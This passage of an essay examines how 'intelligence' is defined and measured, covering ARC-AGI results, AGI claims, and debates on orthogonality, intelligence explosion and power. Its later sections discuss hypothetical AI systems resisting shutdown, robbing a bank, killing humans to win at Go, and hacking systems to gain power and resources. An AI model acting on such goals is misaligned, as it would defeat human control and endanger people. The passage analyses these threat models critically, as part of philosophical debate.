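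ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, has since added two more. ARC-AGI-2 has grid puzzles that are harder for models. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning.

### Results for people and models

Chollet reported that a typical person could solve most of ARC-AGI-1 without practice. Later tests with people showed that untrained humans can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2 and every game in ARC-AGI-3, though not that each person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for some of the models of 2026:

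| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
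| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

According to R&D World, every leading model that ARC Prize tested at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. Chollet had predicted in February that models would master the test in about a year, but GPT-6 did so less than six months after the launch.

The scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another version, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the standard software, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads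 with 81.2%. People remember their earlier thoughts as they play, so the adapter seems a fair way to compare models with people. The standard software is better for comparing models with one another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the September test, GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard software, 62.7%, cost about $26,000, while its score of 99.9% with the adapter cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Most of that paid for their time. Electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

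Small systems have improved too. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on private tasks, using a system that runs offline. The previous year's winner scored 24%, at about 20 cents a task.

The number of actions a player needs is the result most relevant to Chollet's definition. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games. The number of actions is a rough measure of experience, so within these games the model learned from less experience than a typical successful player did.

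### What Chollet concludes from the results

In January 2025 Chollet wrote that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but that passing is little indication of how much. ARC Prize takes a similar view of ARC-AGI-3. In a September post that Chollet reviewed before publication, it called GPT-6 Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that the model had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

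ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the new test is not necessarily another case of the AI effect. ARC Prize also chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. This is a good way to find remaining weaknesses, but it will make machines look weak at each launch, however much they can do elsewhere.

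### Disputes over the measure and the test

Chollet's formula gives no score until someone chooses the tasks and their values. He accepts this and calls the value of one scope of tasks over another "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter's measure similarly depends on the choice of reference machine, and so does Chollet's, because it also uses algorithmic complexity. The choice of tasks is at least easy to see and dispute. Someone who calls a system intelligent in Chollet's sense should say which tasks they mean.

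Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans. Judah Goldfeder and colleagues objected in 2026 to treating humans as the reference for general intelligence. Chollet's own examples show why someone might object. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a very simple program. They also struggle with puzzles in four dimensions. A machine that learned such things quickly would get no credit if we gave those tasks no value. Chollet argues that human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present, and that other kinds of intelligence could exist. His choice makes sense for asking whether a machine learns as well as we do, but is much less useful for asking what a machine might do that we can't.

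An ARC score also differs from the quantity Chollet's formula defines. It is the percentage of tasks solved, or in ARC-AGI-3 a score that reflects the number of actions as well. Nobody calculates the puzzles' generalization difficulty or a model's priors, and no program could calculate them exactly in general. Chollet would reply that the test's design controls these quantities, since everyone gets the same few examples of an unfamiliar rule.

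That reply worked better in 2019. Chollet wrote then that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Today's models have trained on enormous amounts of text and code, and Chollet said in February that the big laboratories had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. Private tasks still prevent a model from looking up the answers, but practice on similar puzzles could count as priors. GPT-6 Astra's small number of actions therefore shows that it had little experience within the games, but doesn't establish a high score on the formula. A human player also has years of experience with objects and games, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair to people, though we don't know the total for either the player or the model.

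ARC may also measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. The July results support this worry, since GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even if the adapter had tripled the lower score, the gap would have been large. November's best models do well on both, which is better evidence of breadth, but both tests still use small, abstract worlds. Chollet recommended checking whether success on a test predicts success at real tasks.

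Finally, a model can get the right answer by the wrong rule. In the puzzle with the red and blue objects, a model might move the red object three squares to the right because that happened to work in every example. In 2025, Melanie Mitchell's research group asked models to state the rules behind their answers to simpler ARC-style puzzles. Some models matched people's accuracy, but they relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people did. Those models are now old, and ARC-AGI-3 makes lucky shortcuts less likely because a player has to act successfully over many turns. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules of the game and plans several moves long, which suggests that it had worked out how the games function.

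## Do arguments about AI change the meaning of "intelligence" partway?

We can check an argument for equivocation by substituting one definition of "intelligence" wherever the word occurs and seeing whether every premise is still true. The earlier argument was that a program which beats everyone at chess is intelligent and can therefore solve unfamiliar problems. If "intelligent" means skilled at chess, then intelligent things can't always solve unfamiliar problems, since Deep Blue couldn't. If it means generally capable, then beating everyone at chess doesn't make a program intelligent. No single definition makes both premises true, so the argument equivocates.

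Sometimes an argument remains valid when "intelligence" keeps a single definition throughout, but it relies on a premise that nobody has established. The critic has then shown that evidence is missing, and the conclusion may still be right.

### From skill to generality

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Readers therefore have no stated meaning to substitute for "AGI" in either claim.

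Others in the dispute do say what they mean. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the early large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas means generality and Bach means efficient learning, so both could be right about the same model.

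In a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current AI has general intelligence, because the best systems do many of the smart things people do and aren't confined to one kind of task. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objected in *Turing cycles* (2026) that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He also called human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", much as Minsky might have. But the argument is still valid, and its premises are at least plausible, if we replace both terms with "the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people". Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, so a reader who concluded that AI now matches Commander Data would be the one changing the meaning.

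People drew a bolder conclusion in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the 20th that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

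Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). In the same post, he called the proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and wrote that nearly every field could speed up beyond what humans can understand (GeenStijl, 2026, *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé*). He also warned of AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

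What the proof shows about Claude depends on the definition:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | What the proof shows |
|---|---|
| Skill | Alpöge and Claude together solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years |
| Generality | Little, because it is a result in one field |
| Universal intelligence | Success in one more kind of environment, which adds a little to the total |
| Optimization power | A huge number of bits, because hardly any texts of that length are valid proofs |
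| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Nothing definite, because nobody has measured Claude's priors and experience |

The proof is excellent evidence of skill, but Wang's prediction about every field is about generality. The optimization power is less impressive than it looks, because a long proof of something trivial would also score a huge number of bits.

It's also hard to say how much of the skill was Claude's. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

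The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result amazing but denied that AGI had arrived. He argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that an AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. This reply itself shifts the meaning of "intelligence" from generality to skill. Most people have general intelligence in the everyday sense, but hardly any of them could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, even with Alpöge guiding them.

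Marcus has a better argument about the tools. Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and answers there are much harder to check. Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which changed little outside chess. That comparison goes too far, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude models also do well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But those games are separate evidence of generality, and the proof adds little to it. Williams thinks AI models might be able to solve the toughest problems in mathematics but "struggle to plan a wedding". Wang's prediction therefore also assumes that methods that succeed where computers can check the answers will succeed where they can't. The charge of equivocation doesn't show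 that this assumption is false.

### From general intelligence to any goal whatever

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for human extinction by AI of equivocation. They reconstruct it from two premises:

- **The singularity claim:** superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
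- **The orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction. The orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who put it a little more cautiously. He held that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any *final goal*, a goal that it pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

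Müller and Cannon think both premises, the singularity claim and orthogonality, are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. When Bostrom discusses the singularity claim, he describes a superintelligence as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals. When Bostrom discusses orthogonality, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Müller and Cannon call this *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to any given goal.

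Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. When it means general intelligence in both, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal, and we should expect a far more intelligent being to be capable of the same. A defender of the thesis would have to show that the AI could not reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon answer that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

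If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon find the singularity claim doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but is no threat to anyone, because it considers nothing except the game. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that seeks electricity, computing power and its own survival because they would help it win. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer has to consider its situation outside the game. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view as the general does would not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

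Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player called "AlphaGo+++". Supporters of the standard argument expect it to realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently do not expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

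Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, which would leave the AI nothing to discover by reflecting. They object that supporters of the argument neither state nor defend this assumption. The second is that the AI might recognise that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. They reply that this would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They seem to be mistaken about the thesis, which concerns an agent's goals and does not limit its knowledge of ethics. A machine that understood ethics perfectly and still wanted only paperclips would be an example of orthogonality.

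In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguished being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but its intelligence would help it reject the false ones, just as it would reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so if the killing didn't change the number of wins, the agent would conclude that the thought is false.

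Häggström then explains why such an agent would rarely change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer is choosing whether to start preserving ecosystems instead. Its present goal is the only standard it has for comparing the two, so it compares how many paperclips each would lead to, and usually keeps the goal it has. He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the new goal, and promise a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

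This explains why a machine could think very broadly about how to reach its goal without ever rejecting that goal, but it assumes that the machine has a single, definite final goal. People have many conflicting desires, and reflection can change which ones they act on. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want, but an AI might be confused in the same way.

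Häggström also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. They might not be if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. Häggström doubts this combination but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three claims were true, our survival wouldn't be guaranteed. Bostrom discussed the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a superintelligence would have moral reasons to replace us with matter that feels more of it.

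Legg and Hutter's phrase, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", can define intelligence in both premises of the standard argument. Müller and Cannon treat this ability as instrumental. AlphaGo succeeds in only one environment, so it is not a counterexample. A machine that far surpassed us in this ability could anticipate our attempts to control it, and the definition does not restrict its goals. The standard argument can therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so the claim that the danger is large needs separate evidence about which goals real systems acquire and whether they keep them.

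Melanie Mitchell raised a similar objection in a Munk Debates podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. She said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense, so we should not call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that powerful systems could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it is very hard to specify fully what we want. His warning is unchanged if we accept Mitchell's use of "intelligent" and call his machine "powerful" instead. Mitchell could still argue that no machine would become so powerful without common sense. That claim is about machines, not about what "intelligent" means, and it may be true, but a machine could understand what people meant without caring about it.

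### From intelligence to self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so by definition such a machine could design better machines than we can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The explosion doesn't follow from the definition, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find.

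Robin Hanson parodied this reasoning in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, until they can take over the world. The story sounds silly because we have little reason to think that one theory explains how to make better jokes, businesses and armies. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is similarly just a name for being better at mental tasks. His objection resembles Minsky's, and it shows that the reasoning assumes the same discoveries improve many mental abilities together. The models of late 2026 have become good at both kinds of ARC test and at mathematics, which is some evidence for this assumption.

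In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of human intelligence, and that most of our ability comes from tools, books and institutions. Scientists already use their results to improve science itself, yet he thought science progresses at a roughly steady rate even as the effort put into it grows rapidly. Yudkowsky replied that the brain still makes an enormous difference, because chimpanzees can't do science even with access to our civilization. The dispute is mostly about facts, and both may be right. Progress may become harder, as Chollet argued, but still go faster if we could also improve the minds doing the science, as Yudkowsky argued.

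The philosopher Tim Crane objects to ranking minds. Interviewed by Arnold in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), he says that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational", and that there is no single scale with a bacterium at the bottom and a philosopher at the top. He concludes that "superintelligence" and "the singularity" are ill-defined.

David Chalmers had already found a way round this problem in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument can use any mental capacity, which he calls G, as long as three things are true:

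1. An increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. We can create systems with more G than we have.
3. Large enough increases in G always bring some increase in another capacity, H, that we care about, such as scientific ability.

If all three hold and nothing interferes, G will keep growing and H will grow with it. For example, if we have 100 units of G and build a system with 110, that system can build one with 121, and so on without limit. But if each gain were half the previous one, the series would run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120. The argument doesn't depend on calling G "intelligence", so neither equivocation nor Crane's objection defeats it. It still needs evidence that a suitable G exists and that the gains do not shrink.

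Yudkowsky's response to the Riemann proof is similar, but more careful than Wang's step from mathematics to every field. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicted that the methods behind the proof would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Marcus's point about checking answers even gives this prediction some support, because researchers can often test whether a change has improved a model. But such tests take time and computing power, and we can't infer from a successful proof how quickly the improvements would get harder.

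### From intelligence to power

Magnus Vinding, who wrote *Reflections on Intelligence*, says many arguments for prioritizing AI contain an "intelligence equivocation". He distinguishes the general ability to achieve goals from advanced cognitive abilities of the kind IQ tests measure. Humans achieve goals using hands, language, machines and a worldwide economy as well as their brains. A vast increase in a system's cognitive abilities therefore needn't bring an equally vast increase in its ability to achieve goals.

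In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They argue that humans gained most of their power through technology, and that people can limit even a very capable AI's power by limiting what they let it control.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes. If "steering" covers events in the world generally, a system that steers far better than humanity is powerful by definition, but the Riemann proof is only weak evidence that such a system is close. If "intelligence" means mathematical reasoning, the proof is strong evidence that a system far more intelligent than humanity is close, but that system wouldn't necessarily have power over the world. Vinding's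 charge therefore defeats any argument that moves directly from mathematical reasoning to power over the world.

The objection that "intelligence" changes meaning partway doesn't defeat an argument that explains how reasoning leads to power. An AI could use our economy instead of building its own, by writing software, paying people or breaking into computers. As Giella reports, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic this year, warned that AI would soon be able to hack any target, transform whole fields overnight and gain "real power and resources". He didn't need the word "intelligence" to say this, and researchers can test for each of these abilities separately.
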